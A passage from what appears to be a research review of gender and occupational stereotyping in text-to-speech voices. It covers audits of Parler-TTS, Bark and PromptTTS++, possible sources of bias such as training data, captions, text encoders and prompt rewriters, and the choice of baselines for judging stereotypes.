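0.215 + 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.38,

where the four terms are the probabilities of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten. So about ten of the 26 jobs would seem to lean female even if no job had an effect of its own. In Bark's first run, eight did. With 100 clips per job, the chance of a false lean towards women would fall to about 2.5%.

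The result for "CEO" also doesn't contradict the lower shares for "CEO" on some Parler-TTS models, because the two systems use the job differently. Bark reads a sentence such as "I work as a CEO" aloud, while Parler-TTS uses "act like a CEO" as an instruction for how to read a separate text. To compare the two kinds of system, an auditor would have to test the job in both the spoken text and the instruction, with the same job list and number of clips.

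### Why a fixed voice can hide a stereotype

In a fixed-voice system, the share of female voices is the same for every job, whether or not the model follows stereotypes. Google Cloud, for example, tells users of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to choose one of 30 preset voices and then describe a style.

Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) show in *Voice or Stereotype?* that a constant output voice can be misleading. They studied speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and answer in speech. They had a language model write first-person passages on topics stereotyped as masculine, neutral or feminine, with no words that reveal the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read each passage in English, Spanish and Mandarin, for a total of 180 recordings.

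Five models then repeated, reworded or summarized the passages. The researchers used pitch, resonance and two gender classifiers to score how feminine each output voice sounded. Feminine topics did not make the output voices sound more feminine. The average shift was −0.018 on a standardized scale, with a margin of 0.020.

The three open models were certain to produce this result because each has a single built-in voice. The two commercial models could vary a little more because they generate the chosen voice anew each time. Four of their 44 tests were significant, when about two would be expected by chance, and one of those four shifts went against the stereotype.

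The models did follow stereotypes when the researchers asked them to name the speaker's gender in one word. The table shows the percentage of times each model named a gender other than that of the synthetic voice.

| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
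| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

OpenAI's gpt-audio misidentified the speaker's gender about 90% of the time when the topic clashed with the voice and 2% of the time when they matched. In English, it got every clashing case wrong, labeling men who talked about feminine topics as women and women who talked about masculine topics as men.

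Liu and colleagues take the low error rate for matching topics as evidence that the models can detect the speaker's gender but that the topic overrides it. That inference is weak, because a model that used only the topic would do equally well on them. Neutral topics are a better test, since guessing would be wrong half the time. Gemini was wrong on only 3% of these, so it clearly could detect the speaker's gender. GLM-4-Voice was wrong on 48%, which is no better than guessing.

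The study used only one male and one female voice per language, so some differences between languages may come from the particular voices. The models are no longer the newest, but some of their successors have a similar problem. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested four newer systems on speakers' accents. Three mostly named the country described in the script. GPT Realtime 2 identified the correct accent in at most 1 of 15 runs for each speaker.

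The 90% figure shows that a model can have strong stereotypes even if its output voice stays constant. It doesn't predict how "nurse" or "CEO" will sound in TTS, because these models were judging a speaker they heard rather than creating one. In a fixed-voice TTS system, a stereotype can affect which preset voice is chosen as well as its delivery. If a developer lets a language model assign one of 30 preset voices to each character in a game, an auditor can run that step many times for "nurse" and "CEO" and count how often it picks a woman's voice.

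### Newer voice models

The audits that put jobs in style prompts cover only open models, including Parler-TTS, VoxInstruct and PromptTTS++, which all date from 2024. *Beyond Controllability* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) audits seven open systems, including Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-VoiceGenerator and VoxCPM2, but its prompts specify gender, age, accent and emotion instead of jobs. It leaves out commercial services such as ElevenLabs Voice Design and Hume's Octave because of restricted access, cost and unannounced changes to the models, which would make the results hard to reproduce.

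They measured how much the voices differ when a user repeats the same broad request. Software turned each clip into a speaker embedding, a row of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. From these they calculated the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct voices in a set and equals 1 if all the clips have the same voice. They first tested 11 embedding programs on real recordings and rejected three because their scores were barely different for 6 speakers and for 240.

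All seven systems produced less varied voices than real speech. Women's voices were also less varied than men's on five of them. Qwen3-TTS had the largest gap, with a score of 16.6 for women's voices and 28.1 for men's, although it almost always produced the requested gender.

In an audit of occupation prompts, the share of female voices doesn't show how alike the voices are. If "nurse" makes Qwen3-TTS produce mostly women's voices and "CEO" mostly men's, the nurses may also sound more alike than the CEOs. Nobody has tested this, but an auditor could calculate the Vendi Score separately for women's and men's voices from each job prompt, using the same number of clips each time.

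Stereotypes also appear in models that generate other sounds as well as speech. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Text-to-Audio Generation Models*, Mohsin, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) prompted AudioGen, AudioLDM and Stable Audio with gender-associated terms and found that the voices often matched social stereotypes.

The table lists what each study tested. The percentages aren't a ranking of the models, because the studies used different prompts, transcripts and defaults.

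| Study | Models | Where the cue appears | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuan and Lee | Four Parler-TTS models | 109 jobs in the style prompt | "Nurse" and "midwife" raise the female-voice share on every model; "CEO" depends on the model and control |
| Chen and colleagues, *The Binding Effect* | VoxInstruct, PromptTTS++, Parler-TTS Mini and Large | Careers, status and personality in the style prompt | Careers nearly decide gender on PromptTTS++ and hardly affect it on VoxInstruct |
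| Chen and colleagues, steering paper | The same four models | 12,800 prompts of the same types | Overall female-voice share ranges from 27% on PromptTTS++ to 78% on Parler-TTS Mini |
| Puhach and colleagues | Bark | 26 jobs in the transcript | About 60% female voices for jobs stereotyped as women's and as men's |
| Ross and colleagues | ElevenLabs Voice Design | Ten positive adjectives in the voice description, no jobs | Listeners heard 26 of 30 voices as men's |
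| Mohsin and colleagues | AudioGen, AudioLDM, Stable Audio | Gender-associated terms in the sound description | Voices often match stereotypes |
| Lin, Dong and colleagues | Seven open models, including Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2 | Gender, age, accent and emotion in the style prompt, no jobs | Women's voices are less varied than men's on five models |
| Liu and colleagues | Five speech-to-speech models | Stereotyped topics in recorded speech | No reliable change in the output voice, but the topic affects the gender the model names |

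## Finding where the shift comes from

A job title can change a synthetic voice because of the recordings the model learned from, the captions on those recordings, the text encoder that processes the prompt, or a rewriter that edits the prompt beforehand. To isolate one of these sources, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. Hardly anyone has done this for job prompts, so most of the published evidence only compares a model's inputs with its outputs.

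### Training recordings

The simplest explanation for a model producing more women's voices would be that its training data contains more speech by women. Kuan and Lee counted the hours of speech in the Parler-TTS training data, which comes from audiobooks with gender labels.

| Model | Women's speech | Men's speech | Women's share of hours | Female-voice share with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
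| Large v1 | 19,110 hours | 24,390 hours | 44% | 75.7% |
| Mini v1 | 19,110 hours | 24,390 hours | 44% | 71.4% |
| Mini v0.1 | 4,680 hours | 5,880 hours | 44% | 12.2% |

Large v1 was trained on more hours of male than female speech, yet it defaults to women's voices. Mini v0.1 was trained on almost the same balance and defaults to men's. The balance of hours alone therefore can't explain either default.

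The number of clips may not explain Mini v0.1's shift, because the count for men is probably wrong. Kuan and Lee list 1.25 million clips of women and 2.77 million of men, which would make the average clip 13.5 seconds long for women and 7.6 seconds for men. In the larger dataset, both averages are about 14 seconds. Even if the count is right, it can't explain why the two newer models favour women.

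The captions may partly explain why the balance of hours matters so little. They normally state the speaker's gender, so the model can learn to produce a woman's voice when the caption mentions a woman, without learning how common women are in the data. A prompt that leaves gender out is unlike most of the training examples, so the gender of the voice may depend on chance details of training.

To test how much the recordings matter, a researcher could draw two training sets of equal size from the same audiobooks, one with 30% women's speech and one with 70%, and train several copies of a model on each. If the default voice changes but the log-odds gap between "nurse" and "person" stays the same, the recordings affect the default but not how much the job title shifts it.

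### Captions

Captions can link a word to a gender even if the training data has equal hours of male and female speech. If most speakers described as "expressive" are men, the model may learn to produce a man's voice for that word. Chen and colleagues report such a skew in the training data for PromptTTS++, where "expressive" occurs 15% more often with male speakers.

For *PromptTTS++* (Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), speech experts annotated 404 of the 2,456 speakers using a list of words such as "young", "raspy" and "sweet". The paper doesn't give counts of how often they applied each word to men and women, and the skew may be tiny. If they had applied "expressive" to 43 speakers, a split of 23 men and 20 women would be a 15% difference, which could easily be chance.

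The skew doesn't match the output well either. "Expressive" leans male in the captions, but PromptTTS++ produced 25% female voices for it, more than for most other personality words in the audit. The average across all 40 words was about 10%.

The captions probably contain no job titles. The experts' words describe voice qualities, and the remaining captions state the speaker's gender and whether pitch, speed and loudness are low, normal or high, reworded by a language model for variety. Yet PromptTTS++ produced no female voices for "electrician" and only female voices for "midwife". The prompt passes through BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, before it reaches the parts that learned from speech, so BERT is the most likely source of the link between these jobs and gender.

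Researchers can check this kind of argument by searching the captions. The Parler-TTS project has released its datasets, pre-processing scripts, training code and weights. If "nurse" never appears in the captions, the model can't have learned directly from them that nurses are women. If it does appear, researchers can count how often it describes a recording of a woman.

The next step is to change the captions and keep the recordings. *LibriTTS-P* (2024) did something similar, training two PromptTTS++ models on speech from the same collection, each with a different set of captions. To study bias, the second set could be a copy of the first, edited so that "expressive" describes men and women equally often. If the voices for "expressive" then differed more between the two models than between two models trained on identical captions, the captions would be the cause.

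### Measuring bias in the text encoder

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the bias to text encoders. To measure it, they use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two rows of numbers:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two rows, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 if the rows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

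For each career, Chen and colleagues calculate its average similarity to a set of female words and subtract its average similarity to a set of male words. If the encoder's numbers for "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.62 to the female words and 0.58 to the male words, the difference would be +0.04, so "nurse" would lean female. They then standardize these differences and combine them for groups of careers, but they don't publish the exact formula for this step or the gendered words.

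The table compares the encoder scores with the average female-voice shares of the models that use each encoder. A positive score means the careers lean female in the encoder.

| | Female-leaning careers | Mixed careers | Male-leaning careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT score | 1.67 | −0.48 | −1.71 |
| PromptTTS++ voices | 100% | 45% | 3% |
| mT5 score | 0.58 | −0.90 | 0.36 |
| VoxInstruct voices | 73% | 71% | 70% |
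| Flan-T5 score | 1.65 | 0.45 | 4.16 |
| Parler-TTS Large voices | 99% | 98% | 77% |
| Parler-TTS Mini voices | 96% | 88% | 63% |

BERT's scores match the output of PromptTTS++, but Flan-T5's scores don't match the output of Parler-TTS. The Flan-T5 encoder rates the male-leaning careers as the most female of the three groups, while both Parler-TTS models give them the fewest women's voices. The mT5 scores don't follow the order of VoxInstruct's shares of women's voices either, though those shares hardly differ.

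Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that the alignment "confirms" that the bias comes from the text representations. A match in one encoder out of three is weak support for that. Even if the scores were random, each encoder would have a one in six chance of ordering the three groups correctly, and there would be a 42% chance that at least one of the three did.

The other results for BERT make its match more convincing. BERT gives negative scores to all five groups of personality words, and PromptTTS++ produces at most 20% female voices for any of them. The two groups with the lowest scores, neuroticism and conscientiousness, also have the lowest shares of female voices, at 0% and 2%.

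Chen and colleagues grouped the careers by what the speech models produced, not by who does these jobs. The groups are the same for all four models, and they separate so cleanly on PromptTTS++ that its output probably influenced the grouping most. Grouping the careers separately for each model, based on that model's output, would be fairer to the other encoders. Plotting all 27 careers individually, with the encoder score on one axis and the female-voice share on the other, would be better still.

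Cosine similarity may also be the wrong measure, because the speech generator doesn't calculate it. During training, the generator learns which patterns in the encoder's output go with which voices, and it may rely on patterns that cosine similarity doesn't capture. Taking the gendered comparison phrases from the training captions, such as "a woman speaks slowly", would bring the measure closer to what the generator learned.

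The encoder can't explain every difference. Parler-TTS Large and Mini share an encoder, yet changing the prompt from high to low status greatly lowers the share of female voices only on Large. This difference must come from the generators or their training.

### Swapping the encoder

All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether the encoder causes the shift, a researcher could train the same speech generator with different encoders. PromptTTS++ suits this experiment because it is small and was trained on only 585 hours of speech.

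1. Train several copies with BERT and several with Flan-T5, using the same recordings, captions and training schedule.
2. Generate at least 100 clips for each career and for a dozen control prompts such as "act like a person".
3. For each copy, calculate how far each career shifts the log-odds of a female voice from the control.

If the encoder causes the shift, copies with the same encoder should shift the same careers in the same direction, and replacing BERT should change the pattern. "Electrician" might then produce some women's voices. If the pattern stays the same with both encoders, it more likely comes from the recordings, the captions or the design of the generator, though both encoders could have learned the same stereotype. The test needs several copies with each encoder because two training runs can differ by chance.

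The researcher can't swap Flan-T5 into a trained model, because the generator has learned to use BERT's output. The encoders should also stay frozen during training so that the recordings and captions can't alter them. Shimizu and colleagues froze all of BERT except its last attention layer, so training could have changed the encoder slightly, and scores from the standard version of BERT may not exactly describe the encoder inside PromptTTS++.

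BERT and Flan-T5 differ in many ways besides their gender associations. A stricter experiment would compare two copies of BERT, one trained further on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the gendered words swapped in half of the sentences. If the gap between "electrician" and "midwife" were much smaller with the second copy, this would be strong evidence that BERT's associations cause the gap.

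### Prompt rewriters

A rewriter can add a gender to the prompt before the speech system receives it. In *Voicing Personas*, Lee, Kang and Shim (2025) used ChatGPT to turn synthetic descriptions of people into style prompts for Parler-TTS Mini v0.1. The descriptions often included a job. In one version, ChatGPT chose from a list of accents, pitches, speeds and tones, and in the other it wrote freely.

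There is a good reason to use a rewriter. The word error rate fell from 22% with the original descriptions to 17% with the list and 18% with free writing. But the rewritten prompts also specified gender far more often:

| | Male | Female | Not specified or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| After rewriting | 64% | 33% | 3% |

These figures come from the version with the list, whose only genders were "male" and "female". That explains why so few prompts left gender open, but not why ChatGPT specified men about twice as often as women. Part of the imbalance may come from the descriptions, since a sample with many programmers would probably produce more men than one with many nurses. Lee and colleagues don't report the mix of jobs.

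The rewritten prompts also gave men and women different voices:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 41% | 15% |
| High pitch | 27% | 62% |
| Analytical tone | 41% | 24% |
| Warm tone | 14% | 44% |

The study tested speech quality on 1,000 descriptions, but the percentages here imply a sample of about 100. For example, 41.3% of men with low pitch fits 26 out of 63, and 61.8% of women with high pitch fits 21 out of 34. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 20 points for the 35-point gap in high pitch and about 19 points for the 30-point gap in warm tone. Both gaps are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

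The results for speed contradict each other. Lee and colleagues report that 61% of all prompts asked for fast speech, but their breakdown by gender gives 35.1% for men and 22.7% for women. Even if every prompt without a gender asked for fast speech, the total would be only about 33%. The percentages in the men's row also fit a group of 97, the number of men and women combined. These figures are too unreliable to show whether the rewriter gives men and women different speeds.

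The pitch labels can exaggerate the difference between men and women because the Parler-TTS captions describe pitch relative to the speaker's gender. If ChatGPT writes "high-pitched female voice" only because women usually have higher voices than men, the speech model may produce a voice that is high even for a woman.

The job could explain some of the link between gender and tone. One published example describes a nurse educator, and the rewritten prompt specifies a woman's voice with a warm, supportive tone. ChatGPT may have chosen the tone because the person is a nurse, because it had chosen a woman, or for both reasons. To separate these explanations, an auditor could submit the same description many times with "he" and many times with "she", then compare the tones.

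Lee and colleagues counted genders in the rewritten text, not in the audio. This matters because Mini v0.1 produces only 12% female voices with no prompt. If it follows the rewritten prompts, about a third of its voices should be female, so a rewriter that favours men could still increase the share of female voices that users hear.

Another language model might have a different skew. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to write stories about people in 15 jobs, using prompts that didn't specify gender. The first version had only learned to predict text, and each later version had one more stage of training. Compared with the first version, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times after further training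 on preferences between answers and 3.1 times after further training on tasks with checkable answers.

The stereotypes remained despite this overall shift towards women. Across all versions, the odds of getting a woman were about 19 times as high for a nurse as for a chef. The example answers don't explain the shift either, since they contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and most of their mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men. A count of the training data would have been a poor guide to the output, as it was with the hours of speech in Parler-TTS.

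These odds come from stories rather than voice descriptions, so they may not carry over to a rewriter. But they show that the skew can change between versions of the same language model, so an auditor should repeat the test whenever a vendor changes the rewriter.

To measure how much the rewriter contributes to the shift, an auditor can send the same job prompts to the speech model with and without rewriting, then compare the share of female voices. The auditor should also test control prompts both ways, because the rewriter may add a gender even to "a person".

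### Inside Bark

Researchers with access to a model's internal stages can also look for the one that determines the voice's gender. Puhach and colleagues did this with Bark, which generates speech in three stages. The first turns the text into semantic tokens, a compact code for the speech to be produced. The second turns these into coarse audio codes, and the third adds detail.

A user can choose a preset voice, which normally influences all three layers. Puhach and colleagues changed the code so that the preset could skip the first layer while the text still passed through that layer. They tested one male and one female preset on their sentences with gendered names and on the Rainbow Passage. They then used regression to estimate how the name, the preset and the first layer affected the chance of a female voice.

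When the preset skipped the first layer, a woman's name raised the estimated chance of a female voice by 11 percentage points, and a man's name lowered it by the same amount. When the preset passed through that layer, the name's effect fell to about 5 points and the preset's effect rose from 45 to 50 points. With a female preset and a man's name, the estimated chance was 80% when the preset skipped the first layer and 91% when it didn't.

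The later layers never receive the text. They can respond to the name only through the semantic tokens, so those tokens must carry some information about gender. This supports Puhach and colleagues' conclusion that Bark infers gender from text in its first layer. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the regression fits straight lines and can give impossible results, such as a 102% chance of a female voice when a female preset skips the first layer and the text has a woman's name.

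The test also used names instead of jobs alone, and Bark showed no systematic stereotype for jobs. The test therefore shows where a strong gender cue enters the model, but not where a job stereotype would arise.

Another experiment could show how much the first layer affects the voice's gender. An auditor could save 20 sets of semantic tokens for "I work as a mechanic" and run the later layers 20 times on each set, with no preset. If nearly all the recordings from a given set have the same gender, the tokens largely determine it. If each set produces a mix of men's and women's voices, the later layers have a large effect.

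### An order of checks

An auditor who finds an unexplained shift should start with the easiest checks. Users of a closed product can usually do only the first three.

1. **Repeat the result.** Generate new clips with the same transcripts, several prompt wordings and a control.
2. **Look for a rewriter.** Turn it off if possible, or save its output and count the genders, pitches and tones for each job.
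3. **Remove the job.** Replace it with a direct description such as "a woman with a low voice". If the system often ignores that too, the problem isn't specific to job titles.
4. **Search the captions.** Count how often the job appears and which gender it describes. Check the balance of recordings as well, but don't expect it to predict the default.
5. **Score the text encoder.** Compare its score for each job with the voices the model produces, and treat a match as a lead to test.
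6. **Change one part.** Retrain with different captions or another encoder, or save the output of an early stage and rerun the later ones. Only this step can show that a particular part causes the shift.

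## Deciding whether a shift is a stereotype

Before calling a shift a stereotype, an auditor has to decide what to compare the voices with. Three common baselines are the model's default, an even split between women's and men's voices, and the workforce share, which is the percentage of women among people who do the job.

### Four jobs, three verdicts

Women made up 26.4% of chefs and head cooks, 87.3% of registered nurses and 3.5% of electricians in the US in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics averages. The averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, so small changes from earlier years mean little. For CEOs, the comparison below uses 30%, roughly the share of women among US chief executives in recent years.

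The table applies all three yardsticks to Kuan and Lee's results for Parler-TTS Large v1. The default is the 81.1% average for their person prompts, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Prompt | Female voices | Gap from default | Gap from even split | Gap from workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 85.6% | +5 | +36 | +59 |
| CEO | 93.4% | +12 | +43 | about +63 |
| Nurse | 99.4% | +18 | +49 | +12 |
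| Electrician | 63% | −18 | +13 | +60 |

The measures give the most conflicting results for "electrician". The job title makes men's voices more common, in line with the stereotype. But most of the voices are still women's, and the share of women is 18 times that among real electricians.

The gender split for "chef" is far from both an even split and the split in the workforce, but it barely differs from the model's default. Both gaps therefore come mostly from the model's general tendency to produce women's voices.

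"Nurse" has the smallest gap from the workforce, but the gap is more serious than it looks because about one registered nurse in eight is a man, compared with only 3 of the model's 500 "nurse" clips. PromptTTS++ has a similar problem with "electrician". Its share of female voices is 0%, only 3.5 points below the workforce share, but a user would never hear a woman.

A close match with the workforce can also be a coincidence. On Mini v0.1, "chef" produces 25.1% female voices, about 1 point below the real share of women among chefs, but the model gives most prompts a man's voice and most chefs happen to be men. For "nurse", the same model's share of female voices is 66 points above its default and 11 points below the workforce share. Measured against the workforce, one of the audit's largest shifts towards women would count as underrepresenting them.

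Workforce figures have practical limits too. The Bureau publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so there are none for nurse midwives or fishing workers, the closest matches for two of the audit's most extreme prompts. Sheriffs have no separate row in the data. The choice of category also matters, since women are 26.4% of chefs but 43.7% of cooks. The figures describe the United States, while people use English-language voices in many countries.

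A stereotype is a common belief, but none of the three yardsticks measures what people believe about a job. An auditor could ask a sample of listeners what percentage of electricians they think are women. Without such a survey, the workforce share is a reasonable guide to the direction of the belief, but not to its strength.

The most useful procedure is to answer a separate question with each yardstick. Comparison with the default shows whether the job title changed the voices, and comparison with the survey shows whether the change follows the stereotype. The workforce share then shows whether the result exaggerates reality, and the even split shows how balanced the mix that users hear is. By this procedure, "nurse" is stereotyped on both models. "Electrician" is probably stereotyped on Large v1, but not on Mini v1, where it produces more female voices than any of the controls. "CEO" on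 Large v1 goes against the stereotype, and "chef" on that model is too close to the default to classify.

### Separating a uniform shift from exaggeration

A model can misrepresent the workforce by overrepresenting women in every job, or by exaggerating each job's existing gender imbalance. To separate these patterns, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited personas written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They asked each model to "Generate a profile", including name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary, for a worker in each of 41 US occupations. They report more than 1.5 million profiles, but their counts for each model and occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

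They compared the profiles with the Bureau's 2023 figures, using a logistic regression. If *w* is the share of women in an occupation's workforce and *m* is the share among its generated profiles, the model is

ln(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = α + β(*w* − 0.36).

The 0.36 is the approximate share of women among workers in the median occupation. The intercept, α, is the predicted share of women for that occupation, so it measures the uniform shift. The slope, β, shows how quickly the generated share rises with the real share, so it measures exaggeration.

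For the four models together, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. The regression therefore predicts:

| Women in the workforce | Women in the generated profiles |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 46% | 62% |

A 20-point difference between two real occupations becomes a 52-point difference between the generated ones. The paper converts the slope into a deviation of +0.17 from parity and calls it small, which hides how steep the curve is for occupations near the middle.

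The evidence for a uniform shift is weaker. The combined result is 6.1 points below the workforce, but three of the models are 7 to 11 points above it. Only Gemini is below, by 7.6 points, and only with a method that gives unusual occupations less weight. An ordinary regression puts it about 1 point above the workforce. The published p-values test whether α is zero, which means 50% women. They compare the models with an even split instead of the workforce, so they don't settle the question.

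The regression also averages over some exceptions. Women were 23% of chefs in the 2023 figures, but 59% to 100% of the chefs these models generated. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of that in the real workforce, and in 20 of those 27 the model generated mostly women.

Most of the models also showed little variety within a job. For DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. If a game studio used such a model to write its characters, nearly all its nurses could be women before the speech system received a prompt.

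### The same split for voices

For voices, it is simpler to use log-odds for both shares:

voice log-odds = *a* + *b* × workforce log-odds.

If the voices match the workforce exactly, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. In van der Linden and colleagues' version, even a perfect match doesn't produce a straight line with a slope of 1.

Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three jobs. The table shows the female-voice shares that three hypothetical speech models would produce. The first multiplies the odds of a female voice by four for every job (*a* = 1.39, *b* = 1). The second doubles the log-odds (*a* = 0, *b* = 2), and the third does both.

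| Women in the workforce | Shift only | Exaggeration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The third model matches the workforce exactly for the first job because its two distortions cancel out. An auditor who tested only that job would conclude the model was accurate.

The same calculation for "electrician", "chef", "cook" and "nurse" on Large v1 gives *a* = 3.1 and *b* = 0.87. A job with equal numbers of men and women would get about 96% female voices, which is a very large uniform shift, with no sign of exaggeration. But replacing "electrician" with "butcher" raises *b* to 1.5, which would count as exaggeration. The large shift towards women appears with either set of jobs, but four jobs are too few to estimate the slope *b*, so an auditor should use every audited job that has a published workforce share.

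### The case for matching the role

A user who types "act like a nurse" wants listeners to recognise a nurse. In a short advertisement, or a game with dozens of minor characters, listeners may hear only one line from which to tell who is speaking. Actors rely on conventions that audiences understand. A drill sergeant who sounds like a librarian may be realistic, but he won't suit a director who needs the audience to recognise a drill sergeant.

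On this view, the workforce is the wrong comparison because someone casting a part wants a recognisable character, not a random member of the workforce. An even split is no better, since a user who generates only one clip never hears the balance. Following convention also saves most users time, and anyone who wants a male nurse can add "male" to the prompt.

Benchmarks reward this kind of matching. For InstructTTSEval, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o infer each role or scenario from a Gemini caption covering 12 features of the voice, including gender. Gemini later judges the synthetic clips and must reject any in which a key attribute, such as gender, clearly conflicts with the prompt. If GPT-4o turned a description of a soothing woman's voice into "a nurse comforting a patient", Gemini might reject a man's voice even though the prompt never mentioned gender. The judging criteria don't say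 how to handle such cases.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS passed 80% of the English role prompts, compared with 67% for the original recordings. The synthetic voices may have followed convention more closely than the actors did. But Gemini also wrote the captions and judged the results, so the scores may be biased towards speech from a related model.

For another benchmark, *Speech-DRAME*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2025) had people rate how well synthetic speech suits a role and scene. They describe this "archetype evaluation" as "stereotype-driven" and give the example of a firefighter who should sound authoritative and calm. Because the ratings come from people, they support the claim that listeners share expectations about how a role should sound.

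Shi and colleagues also trained an automatic judge on these and other ratings. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on the archetype test, but at −0.14 on a separate test that used only human acting. Individual human raters correlated with one another at 0.34 on the acting test. A developer who used this judge to improve a speech model could therefore get voices that fit an archetype but don't act well.

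Training can reward a gender match directly. *CycleSpeech* bases 70% of a speech model's reward on matching a target voice profile. Gender is one of the profile's ten equally weighted fields, so a mismatch lowers the reward by 7% of the maximum. The paper's sample profile describes a confident young man as a leader addressing an assembly. The model also receives a recording of the speaker to imitate, so it doesn't have to infer gender from the role.

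An open-voice system trained with the same reward would have to predict the target gender. Suppose that 70% of the leaders in its training data are men. If the system produced men's voices for leaders 70% of the time, it would match the target gender in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If it always produced a man's voice, it would match in 70%. The reward would therefore favor always using a man's voice for leaders, which is the kind of exaggeration that van der Linden and colleagues found in personas.

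### Gender was not part of the request

The main reply is that "act like a nurse" doesn't specify a woman's voice. Huang and colleagues themselves expect a model to convey a role through changes in delivery, such as speed, volume, intonation and phrasing. A woman can sound as authoritative and calm as Shi and colleagues' firefighter. Fixed-voice systems already depend on delivery to convey a role.

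The argument for matching the role is therefore strong for delivery but much weaker for gender. It also concerns only one clip at a time. Each user who asks for a nurse and hears a woman may be satisfied, but across thousands of users, almost none will hear a man. Human casting directors differ in their choices, so their conventions allow more exceptions. Adding "male" to a prompt helps only users who notice that the model chose the gender for them.

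Some job titles specify gender. A user who types "waitress" or "businessman" has asked for a woman or a man. "Fisherman" is harder to interpret, since many people use it for both sexes. The word greatly lowered the share of female voices on Large v1, but the model may have been responding to the "man" in it. Comparing it with "a person who catches fish for a living" would help separate the effect of the word from the effect of the job.

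A listening test could measure how much gender contributes to recognition. Listeners would hear men's and women's voices generated from the same role prompts, all reading the same neutral sentences, and pick the role from a list of six. If they identified "electrician" equally often from both, using a balanced mix of voices would not reduce recognition. If they identified it more often from the men's voices, the difference would show how much recognition the user would lose with a balanced mix. A director might accept a lot of stereotyping for a 30-point gain in recognition, but that much stereotyping would be hard to justify for a 2-point gain.

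### What sociolinguists object to

Ross and colleagues argue that no acoustic feature is inherently professional. Listeners link certain ways of speaking with certain groups, and those links depend on the culture and the listener. They also point out a circular process in which a company labels a voice in its library "professional", as though this were a fact about the sound, and a user who later asks for a professional voice is likely to get a similar one.

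A deep voice may help some listeners recognise a CEO, but only because they have learned the association. This weakens the claim that a stereotyped voice is simply an accurate one. An auditor can still record which voices a model produces and how a particular group of listeners hears them. The auditor should name that group when reporting the results, because listeners elsewhere might disagree.

Ross and colleagues also criticise earlier audits for reducing bias to two genders assigned by software, which misses race, accent, age and combinations of these traits. In their own test of ElevenLabs, listeners heard few of the voices as women's, and they heard those few as white and American or British. An auditor who counted only gender might report some variety without noticing how little the voices varied in race and accent.

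In the persona audit, Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, although only about half of maids and housekeeping cleaners are Hispanic, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women hold 86% of these jobs, so a gender audit that found mostly women would show little wrong. If a speech system had the same association, it might appear as an accent, which a gender classifier would not measure.

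The yardsticks are difficult to apply to traits other than gender. The Bureau publishes the race and ethnicity of workers in larger occupations, but not their accents. Its figures also rely on how people describe themselves or their household members, while an audit records the race that listeners hear in a voice, and the two can differ even for real speakers. The model's default is the easiest yardstick to extend, because the same listeners can judge the job clips and the control clips.

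Broad categories can hide differences between voices. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) studied the preset voices of ElevenLabs and another speech service, Speechify. Both offered "African" voices, but ElevenLabs had only Nigerian ones, while Speechify had voices representing Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. Speechify had only one high-pitched Indian voice, which separate counts of accents and genders would not show.

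### What is known about harm

The argument that these voices cause harm has three steps: speech models produce skewed voices, listeners hear the speakers as members of social groups, and repeated exposure changes what listeners believe about those groups or about their own prospects. Experiments on synthetic voices support the first two steps. The audits of occupation prompts didn't test the third, because they didn't measure how hearing the voices affected listeners' beliefs or behaviour.

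Most of the evidence these papers offer for the third step comes from other media. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which role models who defied stereotypes made people more motivated and confident, and a study which found that image search results shape perceptions of who works in which fields. Ross and colleagues cite work linking media stereotypes to harm for the people they depict. These findings make it plausible that synthetic voices affect people too, but a photograph of an engineer shows someone doing the job, while an audiobook listener may not know that the narrator's voice came from the prompt "act like an engineer".

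The evidence about accents is more direct. Michel and colleagues surveyed 250 people about preset voices and another 250 about cloned voices, and interviewed 26 people after playing them clones of their own voices. They found that quality differed across five English accents, and they argue that synthetic voice services may reinforce discrimination and exclude some speakers. The study measured the differences in quality, but the wider effect on discrimination is an inference, and the study did not involve job prompts.

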